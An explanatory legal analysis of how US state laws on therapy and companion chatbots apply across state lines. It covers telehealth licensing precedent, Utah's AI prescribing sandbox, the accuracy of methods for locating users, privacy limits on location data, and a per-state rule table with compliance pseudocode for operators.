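MacDonald and Paul Gardner, a Pittsburgh neurosurgeon, sued New Jersey in December 2023 together with patients. One of the patients, a teenager identified as J.A., had a rare cancer as a toddler that MacDonald treated, and needs a scan every year. When a scan showed an anomaly while J.A. lived in New York, MacDonald discussed it with the family by video. The family now lives in New Jersey, where MacDonald has no license. The Hospitalist reports that she already held licenses in six other states, and that treating patients in New Jersey without a New Jersey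 license can lead to five years in prison.

The trial court dismissed the case, *MacDonald v. Sabando*, in May 2025, and the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey affirmed the dismissal on August 31, 2026.

On free speech, the appeals court agreed with the doctors that medical advice is speech and that New Jersey's licensing law restricts it based on its content. Courts usually apply their strictest test to such laws. The judges chose a more lenient test because states had required a license to give medical advice for well over a century. The law passed because the burden was small. The doctors described a $550 fee and a wait of about three months, or $700 and a few weeks through the medical compact, and didn't claim they couldn't afford a license.

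The doctors also argued that the law interferes with commerce between states. The court replied that the law treats all doctors alike, since a New Jersey specialist with patients in many states also has to collect licenses. It added that the burden, a few hundred dollars and a few weeks per doctor, wasn't clearly excessive compared with the benefit to patients.

So a chatbot operator can't expect to win just by pointing out that it must follow many states' rules. It might have a stronger case than the doctors if it could show that one state's rule forces it to redesign its product for the whole country. The court also relied on the long history of licensing doctors and declined to say exactly which other speech that history covers. Another appeals court had upheld New York's licensing of mental health counselors on different grounds in *Brokamp v. James*.

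### A federal rule organized by state

Federal law also applies when a doctor prescribes controlled substances, such as opioids and some psychiatric drugs. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008 generally requires an in-person examination before a doctor prescribes these drugs over the internet. It is named after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of Vicodin that a doctor had prescribed online without ever examining him.

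The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relaxed this requirement in March 2020 and extended the exception four times, most recently through December 31, 2026. On December 2, the DEA (2026) announced a permanent system that starts on January 1, 2027. Doctors with a special registration will be able to prescribe many controlled drugs without first meeting the patient. Psychiatrists and certain other specialists can apply for an advanced registration that also covers more tightly controlled drugs, including common stimulants for attention deficit disorder. The exception remains available until August 15, 2027, which gives doctors time to register.

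Even this national system works state by state. Under the DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a doctor needs an additional DEA registration for every state where they treat patients this way, unless an exemption applies. The doctor must also check state prescription databases, including those of the patient's state, the doctor's own state, states that share data with either, and any state where the patient might fill the prescription. The DEA had proposed requiring a check of every state's database but dropped the idea as unworkable. *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists still expect some provisions to limit access.

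### How clinicians find out where a patient is

Clinicians usually ask patients where they are at the start of each visit, because a home address doesn't show where the patient is that day, and they write the answer in the record. A student from Ohio might call from college in Michigan, for example. The clinician can also use the answer to send an ambulance, which gives the patient a reason to be honest.

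If the patient is in a state where the clinician has no license, privilege or other permission, the clinician may have to postpone the visit or refer the patient to someone else. A compact helps only if both states have joined it and put it into operation.

A chatbot could ask the same question, but people open chatbots without an appointment, often several times a day, and many would find it strange to give their location before every conversation. An operator that doesn't ask has to rely on technical signals such as IP addresses.

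### What carries over to chatbots

The telehealth rule that applies most easily to chatbots is that the patient's location determines which state's law governs. New Jersey has the same reason to protect a patient in Newark whether the advice comes from a doctor in Boston or a server in Oregon.

Like telehealth doctors, chatbot operators have to follow many sets of state rules. A doctor can add states one at a time, as patients need them, and doctors in the medical compact average only about three licenses each. A public chatbot has users in every state soon after launch, so its operator faces all the rules at once. But the operator can write a rule once and apply it to millions of conversations, while a doctor has to remember it at each visit. The cost per user may be tiny for a large company, but a small company has to do nearly the same legal work and spread the cost over far fewer users.

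Licensing compacts don't suit chatbots because they rely on each license belonging to a particular person who has passed an examination, has a disciplinary record and can lose the right to practice. An operator can change a chatbot overnight by replacing the underlying model or editing its system prompt, so a state's examination of the product might not apply to the version its residents use a few months later.

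A license for chatbots wouldn't remove most of the differences among companion laws either. Those laws mostly regulate what a chatbot does, and compacts leave such rules to each state. Even if Washington and Georgia both recognized the same chatbot license, Washington could still require a reminder every hour for minors, and Georgia every three hours.

### Utah's staged permission for software

Utah can give software limited permission without licensing it. Its AI office can agree with a company to relax particular state rules for a supervised test, but only if the agency that regulates the industry joins the agreement. In October 2026, the office and the state's licensing division made such an agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit.

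Utah's AI prescribing pilot reduces physician review in stages, Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterward, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

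The permission is narrow in other ways too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months from the day Nolla makes the service available, and covers only the service in the company's proposal. Nolla has to obey every law the agreement doesn't expressly waive, and can't use its terms of service to escape liability if the AI's output harms someone. The agreement says it is not an "endorsement or approval" by the state.

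Utah used a similar design in an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then about 10 percent of later ones at random. The state's medical board objected to letting the AI authorize refills independently. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) replied that it looked forward to involving the board more in vetting and oversight.

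Stages like these suit acne treatment better than mental health conversations. A prescription is a single decision that a physician can approve or reject in advance. If a clinician had to approve every reply in a conversation about grief, the user might wait hours for each one. The clinician could review conversations afterward, but by then the user would already have read any harmful reply.

The number of cases reviewed would also have to be different. If physicians check 500 prescriptions and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level. An error that happens once in 10,000 cases has about a 95 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500. Missing such an error may be acceptable when a cream causes a rash, but not when a chatbot gives a suicidal person dangerous encouragement. To test a chatbot for that risk, a state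 would need a much larger sample, or tests that concentrate on high-risk conversations.

Utah has nevertheless used these agreements for mental health. One of its first was with ElizaChat, for an app that schools can offer to teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

### Could states recognize one another's approvals?

Several other states have created similar programs, often called regulatory sandboxes. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware. If Utah has already tested a chatbot, Arizona could in theory accept the result without requiring a second trial.

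For now, Utah's agreements contain little that Arizona could accept. They relax Utah's own rules for one company, and Utah expressly says they are not approvals. They also can't waive another state's law, so if a Utah patient tried to fill an AI prescription in Idaho, the pharmacist would have to work out whether Idaho law recognizes it. Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act wouldn't solve this problem, because its waivers would apply only to federal regulations.

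To recognize one another's approvals of a chatbot, states would have to agree on which version they are approving, including its system prompt and safety filters, and which changes require a new test. They would also need to tell one another about harmful incidents, as members of the Counseling Compact already do with disciplinary information about counselors.

States would then have to decide which state grants approval. Counselors must live in the state whose license they use, so they can't easily choose a lenient licensing board. A company can set up an office almost anywhere, so operators might all apply to the most lenient state. A common minimum standard would reduce this risk, but states would have to negotiate it and keep it current as the models changed. The social work compact is a discouraging precedent because it has not yet issued any licenses, and operators may replace their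 models several times in the time it has already taken.

Some states also disagree about whether to allow AI therapy without a licensed professional. Illinois can accept a psychologist from another state because it licenses psychologists itself. But it prohibits this kind of AI therapy, so accepting Utah's approval would mean giving up that prohibition.

States that allow these products could start by sharing evidence, as New Jersey already does when it licenses doctors. A doctor licensed in a state with equivalent standards doesn't have to retake the examination, but must still apply for a New Jersey license, pay the fee and follow New Jersey law. Similarly, a state could accept a safety test that an operator had run for Utah while keeping its own rules on reminders, crisis referrals and minors. Each legislature could do this without waiting for a compact, and the operator would have to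 run the expensive test only once for each version of its chatbot.

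## Which state's law applies and how an operator locates the user

Telehealth law usually treats care as taking place where the patient is. Most chatbot laws also depend on where the user is, but the wording varies, and a few leave out the user's location. A state's law may apply because the person is in the state, because the product is available there, or possibly because the person lives there. Before choosing how to locate users, an operator has to know which of these facts it needs to establish. A billing address, for example, is decent evidence of where someone lives but doesn't reliably show where they are today.

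### Presence, availability and silence

Utah's law is the clearest about whom it protects. The Utah Code defines a "Utah user" as an individual located in the state when they access or use the chatbot. The law therefore covers a Florida tourist who opens the app in Park City, but not a Utah resident who opens it in Florida.

Illinois and Nevada law can apply before a user types a message. Illinois's act forbids advertising or offering unlicensed therapy "to the public in this State", so an advertisement shown in Chicago could violate it even if nobody there downloads the app. Nevada's act forbids companies from making available to people in Nevada any system built to provide therapy, so they have to keep people there from using it.

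Nevada's rule on claims is broader. It limits what a company may program a system to claim if the system is available in Nevada, but its ban on the company's *own* statements has no stated geographic limit. A court would probably still require some connection to Nevada, even though the literal text would cover a billboard in Ohio, because courts usually presume that a state legislature is regulating events connected to the state.

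| State | Words that set the law's reach | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | "located in the state" | Presence during use |
| Illinois | "to the public in this State" | Presence when the company offers or advertises therapy |
| Nevada | "by a person in this State" | Availability to people present there |
| New York (2025 law) | "for personal use within the state" | Use in the state |
| California (SB 243), Georgia, Oregon, Washington | "a user in the state" or "users in this state" | Availability to people present there |
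| Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa | "to the public" | Not stated |
| Colorado | "to a consumer" (official summary) | Depends on how the law defines "consumer" |

The four states that share a row have the same drafting problem. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines an operator as someone who makes a platform available to a user in the state, but its duties apply to "a user" without specifying where. A company with one customer in Fresno would then seem to owe California's disclosures to its customers in Maine.

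The Washington Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) has the same gap, but its opening section describes the aim as governing the operation of chatbots "in Washington state". That supports the narrower reading, under which each state protects the people inside it. The Oregon Legislative Assembly avoided most of the problem in its law's central duty, which forbids operators to give "users in this state" access without a crisis protocol.

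Coverage is less clear under laws that don't specify a location. Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) covers services open to the public and sets duties toward "account holders", but doesn't say where the services or account holders must be. If a 16-year-old from Boise uses a chatbot on a school trip to Seattle after both states' laws take effect, Washington's law applies because she is there. Idaho could argue that its law still protects her because she opened the account at home. The operator doesn't have to resolve this for reminders, since Washington's hourly notice also satisfies Idaho's three-hour rule.

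The Iowa General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Services* also leaves the question open, but it requires the attorney general to adopt rules, which could settle the question before the law applies in July 2027. The Hawaii Legislature described its purpose as protecting "the State's consumers", a phrase that fits residents at least as well as visitors.

Colorado's companion law may be the exception that depends on residence. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the official summary of that law, describes an operator partly as someone who offers the service "to a consumer". Colorado's general privacy law defines a consumer as a Colorado resident. If the companion law uses the word in the same sense, a Denver resident might keep some of its protection while traveling out of state.

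### Where summaries change the trigger

Lawyers often write "residents" when they mean people in a state. *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services* (Ceriotti and Fowler) concludes that the Illinois act applies to all providers "serving Illinois residents", wherever the provider is, but the act never mentions residents. The same article also refers to services "in Illinois or to Illinois residents", which includes services to visitors.

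The difference between where a client lives and where the client is located seldom matters for a therapist whose clients all live nearby. But an operator whose software relied on residence would fail to apply Illinois law to a visitor in a Chicago hotel, who is probably covered, and would apply it to an Illinois resident visiting Florida, who probably isn't.

*New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* (Cunningham, Witt and Acheson, 2026) keeps closer to the statute, describing New York's 2025 law as covering operators with users "located within New York state". The definition that Public.Law reproduces refers to *use* within the state, but the two wordings have the same effect for someone using a chatbot on a phone.

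### A Utah resident in Chicago, then Indiana

Suppose a woman from Salt Lake City uses an app that offers therapy through a language model. She travels to Chicago, opens the app in her hotel, and continues the conversation that evening on a train to Gary, Indiana.

While she is in the Illinois hotel, she isn't a Utah user, so Utah's rules for mental health chatbots don't apply. Illinois law applies if "the public in this State" includes visitors, which is the natural reading. The act's stated purpose is to safeguard "individuals seeking therapy", without mentioning where they live. The app therefore can't lawfully offer her therapy in the hotel, even if it meets every condition in Utah.

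The train then crosses into Indiana, which appears on none of the published lists of states with a therapy or companion law. Indiana's licensing and consumer protection laws still apply, but the state has no specific rule against the app. The operator could restore the therapy feature there, but that wouldn't undo an earlier violation in Chicago.

A user may send a message just before leaving Illinois and receive the reply just after. The statute doesn't address this. The cautious approach is to apply the Illinois rule until the operator has good evidence that she has left, because a few more minutes without the feature are only a small inconvenience to her.

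It is harder to decide which state's law covers her conversation history. Utah forbids the supplier to sell what a Utah user types or use it to choose advertisements. She was a Utah user when she wrote messages at home last week, so the sensible reading is that they stay protected while she travels. The messages she writes in Chicago seem to fall outside that rule. An operator could label each message with the state it came from, but giving the entire history Utah's protection would be simpler.

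When a Utah user returns home from a trip, Utah law applies again. It requires the app to give a new notice that it is AI after seven days without use. If she was away for ten days but used the app in other states, she probably doesn't need a new notice, because the law's text refers to access in general. Showing one anyway would take almost no effort.

### What an IP address measures

Databases that match IP addresses to places rely on registration records, information from internet providers and measurements of how long data takes to travel. The location they give is often closer to the provider's equipment than to the user.

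Independent researchers have mostly tested these databases on countries and cities, so their accuracy for US states is harder to establish. *IP Geolocation Databases* (Poese et al., 2011) compared several databases with the known locations of a large European provider's addresses and found them dependable for countries but not for cities. MaxMind, a major supplier, has at different times estimated its own accuracy for US states at roughly 80 to 90 percent.

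If a chatbot had a million US users and usage followed population, about 37,000 of them would be in Illinois. At the higher figure, a block based on IP addresses would miss about 3,700 of those users. It would also block a similar number of people in other states if the errors were spread in proportion to population.

Someone on home broadband in the middle of Texas is easy to place in Texas, but phones are harder to locate because a mobile carrier sends many customers' traffic onto the internet through shared gateways. *Cellular Data Network Infrastructure Characterization and Implication on Mobile Content Placement* (Xu et al., 2011) examined four large US carriers and found only about four to six gateways in each network. Carriers have probably added more since then, but a phone can still appear to be in the gateway's state rather than the user's.

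Some databases also list a specific location for an address when only its country is known. Kashmir Hill (2016) reported in *How an internet mapping glitch turned a random Kansas farm into a digital hell* that MaxMind had assigned more than 600 million IP addresses to one farm. MaxMind knew only that the addresses were in the United States, so it had chosen a point near the center of the country. An operator that converted those coordinates into a state would have applied Kansas law to all of them. Databases usually include an estimate of uncertainty, which the operator should check along with the location.

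Privacy tools can also make users appear to be in the wrong place. Apple's Private Relay replaces a Safari user's IP address with one from the same general area or, if the user prefers, from anywhere in the same country and time zone. With the second setting, a person in Chicago could appear to be in Texas. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through another computer, so the user appears to be wherever that computer is. Many people use VPNs for work or general privacy, so using one isn't evidence that a person wants to avoid a state's law.

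### The other evidence

A phone can estimate its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and cell towers. Under open sky, a smartphone's estimate is typically off by about 16 feet, according to GPS.gov, the US government's site on the satellite system. That is almost always accurate enough to identify the correct state unless the person is near a border. Errors are larger indoors, and a laptop without a satellite receiver relies mostly on Wi-Fi.

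The main weakness of device location is that people can refuse to share it. iOS and Android also let users share only an approximate location, which can be off by a mile or more. That is accurate enough to identify the state for a user in Salt Lake City, but it may not be for one on Chicago's southeast side, where Indiana can be a few blocks away.

A billing address shows where the card's owner receives statements, or did when they entered it. It doesn't change when the user travels, and it is often wrong for students and people who have recently moved. The operator won't have one for free users, and may never receive one for users who subscribe through an app store. A billing address would be most useful under a law that depended on residence.

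The state a user chose when creating an account has the same weakness, and the user may have chosen it carelessly. Asking "Which state are you in right now?" at least asks where the user is now, but the answer can be false or out of date an hour later. A single accuracy rate for this method would mean little, because accuracy depends on whether the user gains anything by lying. A telehealth patient has a reason to answer truthfully, since they may need an ambulance, but a chatbot user might see only that one answer unlocks a feature.

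For the woman on the train, these methods would probably give the operator the following evidence.

| Evidence | In the Chicago hotel | On the train in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Illinois on hotel Wi-Fi | Indiana, or Illinois if the carrier's gateway is there |
| Device location | Illinois | Indiana, with doubt near the border |
| Billing address | Utah | Utah |
| State on the account | Utah | Utah |
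| Her answer | Illinois, if the app asks | Illinois, unless the app asks again |

Choosing the state that most of the data indicates would be a mistake. Billing and account data both indicate Utah whether the user is in Gary or Chicago, because both describe her home. The phone's time zone wouldn't help either, since Gary and Chicago keep the same time.

### How betting companies check location

Online sports betting has the most demanding location checks in common use. States that allow it generally require bettors to be physically in the state when they bet. Federal law also gives companies a reason to check, because the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 exempts betting within a single state only if that state's rules require age and location checks designed to block minors and people outside the state.

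Under the same act, the route that data takes between computers doesn't determine where a bet was made. This rule fits chatbots well, since a conversation between a user in Reno and a company in San Francisco might pass through servers in Oregon.

A betting app usually uses a specialist company to check the user's location. The company's software compares the phone's own location with nearby Wi-Fi networks and the IP address, and looks for signs that the user has falsified the location or is controlling the device from elsewhere. The app repeats the check during a session, and more often near a border. If it can't reliably determine the location, it refuses the bet.

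This precision affects how people behave. Before New York opened mobile betting in January 2022, some New Yorkers cycled or drove across the George Washington Bridge and placed bets as soon as they reached New Jersey.

The system also rejects people who are in the right place. When New Jersey opened online casinos in November 2013, the first location checks turned away some players who were inside the state. Later software improved on this, but a system that refuses every doubtful case will always exclude some eligible people. Wrongly rejecting just 1 percent of a million eligible users would exclude 10,000 people. A bettor who is turned away misses a bet, but someone who has come to rely on a chatbot at night could have nobody to talk to.

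Checking users' locations also costs money. If each check cost one cent and a million users each opened a chatbot five times a week, the operator would pay $50,000 a week, or about $2.6 million a year. A betting company can cover this fee from the bet that follows, but many chatbot conversations bring in no money.

The therapy laws in Illinois, Nevada and Utah don't require checks like these or set any other technical standard for location. A regulator could still point to betting as proof that better checks exist, and the argument would be strongest against an app that serves most states but claims to block Illinois.

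### What happened when websites blocked states

Pornography websites show more closely how blocking affects ordinary users. Several states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. In May 2023, when Utah's law took effect, Pornhub, one of the largest sites, blocked visitors who appeared to be in the state. In Louisiana it checked ages instead, and its parent company reported that traffic from the state fell by about 80 percent.

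Some people in states with age-verification laws for pornography sites kept watching pornography. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compared internet searches in those states with estimates of what would have happened without the laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent. Searches for the largest that didn't rose by 48 percent, and searches for virtual private networks rose by 24 percent.

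The study measured searches rather than visits, and some people who searched for VPNs may never have used one. But it shows why an operator can't judge whether a block works by the drop in traffic that appears to come from the state. Users who now appear to be in another state are no longer counted in that traffic, even though they still use the service.

Mental health chatbots may lead to less of this. People have more reason to hide when they visit a pornography site than when they use a mental health chatbot, and someone who loses access to a therapy app can easily open a general assistant instead.

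### The privacy cost of knowing

Several state privacy laws treat precise location as sensitive data. California's general privacy law sets the threshold at a radius of 1,850 feet, and several other states use 1,750 feet. An operator that collects location data this precise has extra duties, which may include asking for consent or letting users limit how it uses the data. Much less precise data is enough to identify a user's state.

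A user's location alone can also reveal health information. Utah's chatbot law defines individually identifiable health information as any information relating to a person's physical or mental health or condition. A record placing someone at a psychiatric clinic every Tuesday could fit that definition. If it did, the operator could send such records to a location-checking company only under Utah's exception for contractors.

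California further restricts the use of location data around certain clinics. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes AB 45, which since January 2026 has prohibited collecting the location of a person at a family planning center, except as necessary to provide what the person requested. The law also bars companies from drawing a virtual boundary around such places to identify or track people seeking care.

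A chatbot that checks a user's precise location all day would collect this data even if the operator didn't intend it to. The operator could argue that it needed the location to provide the conversation lawfully, but the user asked only for the conversation. The exception may not cover the location checks, especially if a less precise method would have worked.

The safest design is for the app to determine the user's state on the phone and send the operator only the state's name and the time. The operator never receives the coordinates, so it can't leak them or hand them over in response to a subpoena. The drawback is that near state borders, the operator can't later check whether the phone was right. This design also requires an app, because a website usually receives the coordinates if the user agrees to share their location.

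### When the location remains uncertain

An operator needs to determine which state a user is in only when the plausible states have different rules for the product and the user's age. If the evidence points to either Indiana or Ohio, for example, the same rule applies in both, because neither state has a therapy or companion law on the published lists.

The operator could therefore start with every user's IP address and its estimated uncertainty, then ask for a user's location only when the answer would change what the chatbot must do. Most users would never be asked. The woman on the train would be asked near the border, and the operator could rely on her answer for a few hours rather than for the life of the account. If she expresses suicidal thoughts, the crisis referral should come before the location question.

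Her answer may conflict with the other evidence. If she chooses Indiana while the app's IP data suggests Chicago, a shared mobile gateway could explain the difference. But if she chooses Indiana while on a Chicago hotel's Wi-Fi, a mobile gateway wouldn't explain it, and the operator would have trouble defending a decision to believe her. The operator could then let her either share her device's approximate location or continue without the therapy feature.

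An operator can avoid having to determine which state's law applies by following the stricter rule, which works well when that rule has few drawbacks. If a known minor might be in Georgia or Alabama once Georgia's law takes effect, the operator can send a reminder every hour, the interval the Georgia General Assembly set for minors (although some summaries give three hours). At worst, a reminder that Alabama doesn't require will annoy the user.

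A general-purpose assistant can follow Illinois's stricter rule on therapy by declining to act as a therapist while still discussing the user's problem, but an app built only for therapy would have to refuse service.

Refusing users whose location is uncertain gives the operator the best protection against liability under a law like Nevada's, which forbids making an AI system built to provide mental health care available. But refusal most affects people the operator has no reason to suspect, such as those who live near a state border or hide their IP address for privacy. The app can still show them the 988 number on the refusal screen.

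Legislatures have mostly not said how certain an operator must be of a user's location. The companion chatbot laws in California and Oregon specify how sure an operator must be that a user is a minor, but not how sure it must be of where the user is. The acts in Illinois, Nevada and Utah have no defense for a reasonable mistake about where a user was.

Some penalty provisions let an operator argue that it made a reasonable effort to locate its users. Illinois sets its penalties according to the harm and the circumstances, so the department could be more lenient with an operator that got a mobile user's location wrong than with one that never checked. Georgia's civil penalty of up to $10,000 applies to *knowing* violations, and the state counts a separate violation for each affected user on each day. An operator there would want to show that it had a sensible way of locating users and how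 many it had placed in Georgia.

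## Choosing between one national rule, state-by-state rules and withdrawal

An operator that knows roughly where its users are can respond to differing state laws in three ways. It can apply one uniform rule that is strict enough for every state. It can use a rule table to vary the chatbot's behavior by state. Or it can withdraw from the states whose laws it can't meet by geoblocking them. Companies have publicly adopted uniform rules and withdrawn from states, and some have changed little except how they describe their products.

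### What companies have done

Slingshot AI launched its app Ash on July 22, 2025, with a press release titled *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). Illinois's governor signed the state's therapy law on August 1. By August 6, people in Illinois could no longer set up a profile, and a pop-up read "we've decided not to operate in Illinois", according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). By late September, Slingshot was using Ash to ask Illinois users to email their legislators. An Associated Press story in Newsday quotes the company's complaint that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving the chatbots it targeted free to cause harm.

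Slingshot AI has also used milder descriptions of the app. In undated slides on the Food and Drug Administration's website, it calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress. In June 2026 its app store listing, *Ash*, offered "mental health and emotional support". Neither document explains the wording, so it may have nothing to do with the state laws.

Earkick stayed in Illinois and changed how it described its chatbot. The company had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist. When users called it one in their reviews, the company adopted the word so that the app would show up in searches. In September 2025 it dropped therapy terms again, replacing "Your empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, its chief executive, told the Associated Press that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy".

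Changing the wording costs almost nothing and can be enough to comply with a law like Tennessee's, which restricts only claims. It helps less in Illinois and Nevada, where the laws also cover the service itself.

Earkick disappeared from Apple's App Store in April 2026, and Youper, another mental health app, left both major app stores late that month. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, was testing both apps at the time and had just sent the companies its preliminary findings. Its report, *AI Mental Health Apps*, states that the two apps had together claimed more than 3 million users and that the companies gave no notice or public explanation. The report does not link the departures to state law.

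Large operators have tended to change their products everywhere. On August 4, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would prompt users to take a break during long sessions, without limiting the prompts to particular states. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25, in effect withdrawing from an age group instead of a state.

### A rule table for one wellness companion

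Suppose a company offers a wellness companion that remembers earlier conversations, asks users how they are feeling and suggests exercises for stress. The table below shows what chatbot laws enacted in five states by December 2026 would require on July 1, 2027. It treats users of unknown age as minors in New York and California because both states' newer laws encourage operators to do so.

| State and age group | Availability | Claims | Notices and session time | Crisis steps |
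|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, all ages | As self-help, after legal review; not as therapy | Nothing that offers therapy | None | None |
| Nevada, all ages | If not built to provide professional care | Self-help; no professional care or titles such as "counselor" | None | None |
| Utah, all ages | Yes, including as therapy | May offer help with mental health conditions | Before first use, after seven days away, and when asked | Needed only for the affirmative defense |
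| New York, confirmed adults | Yes | No false credentials | At the start (once a day is enough) and every 3 hours | Detect suicidal or self-harm expressions; refer to a service such as 988 |
| New York, minors and unknown ages | With the 12 prohibited features off | Also no claim to be human or to have a professional relationship with the user | Same as for adults | Same as for adults |
| California, confirmed adults | Yes | Nothing implying that a licensed professional provides the care | If a reasonable person would think the chatbot is human | Published protocol; refer to a crisis service |
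| California, minors and unknown ages | Memory and push notifications off by default; no diagnosis or treatment | Also no claim to be sentient | Periodic notices; 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day by default | Refer; if the threat is credible and imminent, alert a linked parent or give a direct way to reach 988 |

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis of SB 1119, describes the California crisis step for minors. The law lets the operator use the direct link instead of alerting a parent.

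If the company marketed the same chatbot as therapy, Illinois and Nevada would change to "unavailable", while Utah would still allow it. New York and California have no general ban on AI therapy, but their professional licensing laws would still apply.

"None" in the table means that the state's therapy law sets no such duty. The operator can still set a higher standard, and it would be hard to defend a wellness companion that ignored a suicidal user in Nevada because the state's entry was "None".

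### Consulting the table

The software needs to look up the rule for every message, because the date, the user's location or what the operator knows about the user's age can change during a conversation.

```
# Each row holds: state, age_group, product, start, end, version,
# available, claims, notices, time_limits, crisis_steps

function find_rule(state, age_group, product, now):
    rows = rows that match state, age_group and product,
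           where start <= now < end
    if no row matches, or two share the highest version:
        alert the compliance team
        return STRICT_DEFAULT
    return the row with the highest version

for each message:
    now  = current date and time in the user's state
    rule = find_rule(state, age_group, product, now)

    if the message signals a crisis:
        follow rule.crisis_steps
    else if rule.available is false:
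        explain why, show 988, close the feature
    else if the session or daily time limit has passed:
        explain why, show 988, end the session
    else:
        if a notice is due under rule.notices:
            show it
        reply within rule.claims

    record now, state, age_group, product, rule.version
```

The crisis check runs before any time limit or block is applied, so that neither replaces a referral. California's default limits also require two timers, one for the session and one for the day, because with only a session timer a teenager could start a new session every hour.

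Each row has a start and an end date. For minors in California, the first row covers 2026, when three-hour reminders are required. The second covers the gap from January through June 2027, when the operator can keep sending those reminders voluntarily. The third starts on July 1, 2027, when most of SB 1119's duties take effect.

A new law can also take effect in the middle of a conversation. If a 16-year-old in Buffalo is using the chatbot at 11:50 p.m. on December 31, 2026, New York's second law takes effect ten minutes later. From his first message after midnight, the chatbot applies the new row and can no longer use what he said last week about his parents' divorce.

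Version numbers let the operator correct its own mistakes. If its lawyers discover in March that a row has been wrong since January, they add a corrected row with the same dates and a higher version number. The software uses the corrected row from then on. The old row stays in the table, so the operator can still tell which users got the wrong treatment.

### When a uniform rule works

Many of these duties only require operators to add something, so an operator can satisfy them all by adding everything that any state requires. Utah's law requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is AI "and not a human". California's notice must say that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". *Notifications* (New York State Legislature, 2025) requires a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice "This chatbot is AI, not a human" covers all three. A prompt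 that only suggests a break, like the one OpenAI announced, wouldn't satisfy New York because it lacks this statement.

A chatbot could also meet the timing rules for adults in all five states by giving a notice at the start of every conversation, every three hours after that and whenever someone asks.

One national rule can satisfy every state's law if no state prohibits something that another requires. The product must also still be worth offering after the operator removes everything that any state prohibits.

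A therapy chatbot does not meet the second condition. Utah's law doesn't require anything that Illinois prohibits, so a company can comply with both by not offering therapy in either state, but this would leave it without a product.

Crisis records for minors may fail the first condition. Colorado's draft rules effectively require a record of recurring danger signs, which New York's second law may forbid the chatbot to use. With a rule table, the operator can keep the record in Colorado and not use it in New York. State-by-state rules resolve most conflicts of this kind because a conversation usually takes place in one state, but they don't help when two states' laws govern the same conversation.

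### A practice licensed in Illinois and New York

Suppose a practice employs psychologists and social workers who treat clients in Illinois and New York. It wants to give clients a chatbot to talk to between appointments. The chatbot would remember what clients said, ask unprompted how they felt and talk with them about their lives, so it would count as an AI companion under New York law.

The Illinois act bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". The New York State Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A practice subject to both laws appears to be required to detect despair and forbidden from doing so.

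For most of its clients, though, only one of the laws applies. New York's law covers use within New York, so it doesn't apply to a client in Chicago. Illinois also forbids clinicians to let AI interact with clients in therapeutic communication, so turning the detector off would make the chatbot more dangerous and probably still leave it unlawful there.

The case is just as simple when a client is in Albany and the clinician is licensed only in New York. The Illinois limits apply to people who hold an Illinois license, so the practice follows New York law and keeps the detector on.

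The difficult case is a client in Albany whose clinician holds both licenses. The act's limits on clinicians don't mention where the client is, unlike the Illinois ban on offering unlicensed therapy to the public. Under the state supreme court's 2005 decision in *Avery v. State Farm*, Illinois courts presume that a statute has no effect outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. That should protect a clinician who works from an office in Albany. The presumption is less reassuring for a clinician who sets up the chatbot from an office in Chicago, because the "allowing" then happens in Illinois.

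The practice might argue that its detector finds *expressions*, as New York requires, and not mental states, because a filter that looks for "I want to kill myself" only matches words. But a regulator could answer that the only reason to match those words is to learn whether the person is suicidal. The argument is also strongest for the simplest detectors, which miss indirect signs. Mondaq points out that New York's law doesn't define "expression", so a practice can't be sure that a short list of phrases would satisfy New York either.

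Even on the strictest reading, the practice can obey both laws. New York requires detection only from those who offer a companion chatbot, so the practice could withhold the chatbot from clients of clinicians with Illinois licenses. But some New Yorkers could then lose access to it because their therapist is also licensed in Illinois.

Illinois is unlikely to enforce that reading, but a clinician who guesses wrong risks a penalty. The practice could ask the state's licensing department for written guidance first, or let only clinicians without an Illinois license oversee the chatbot.

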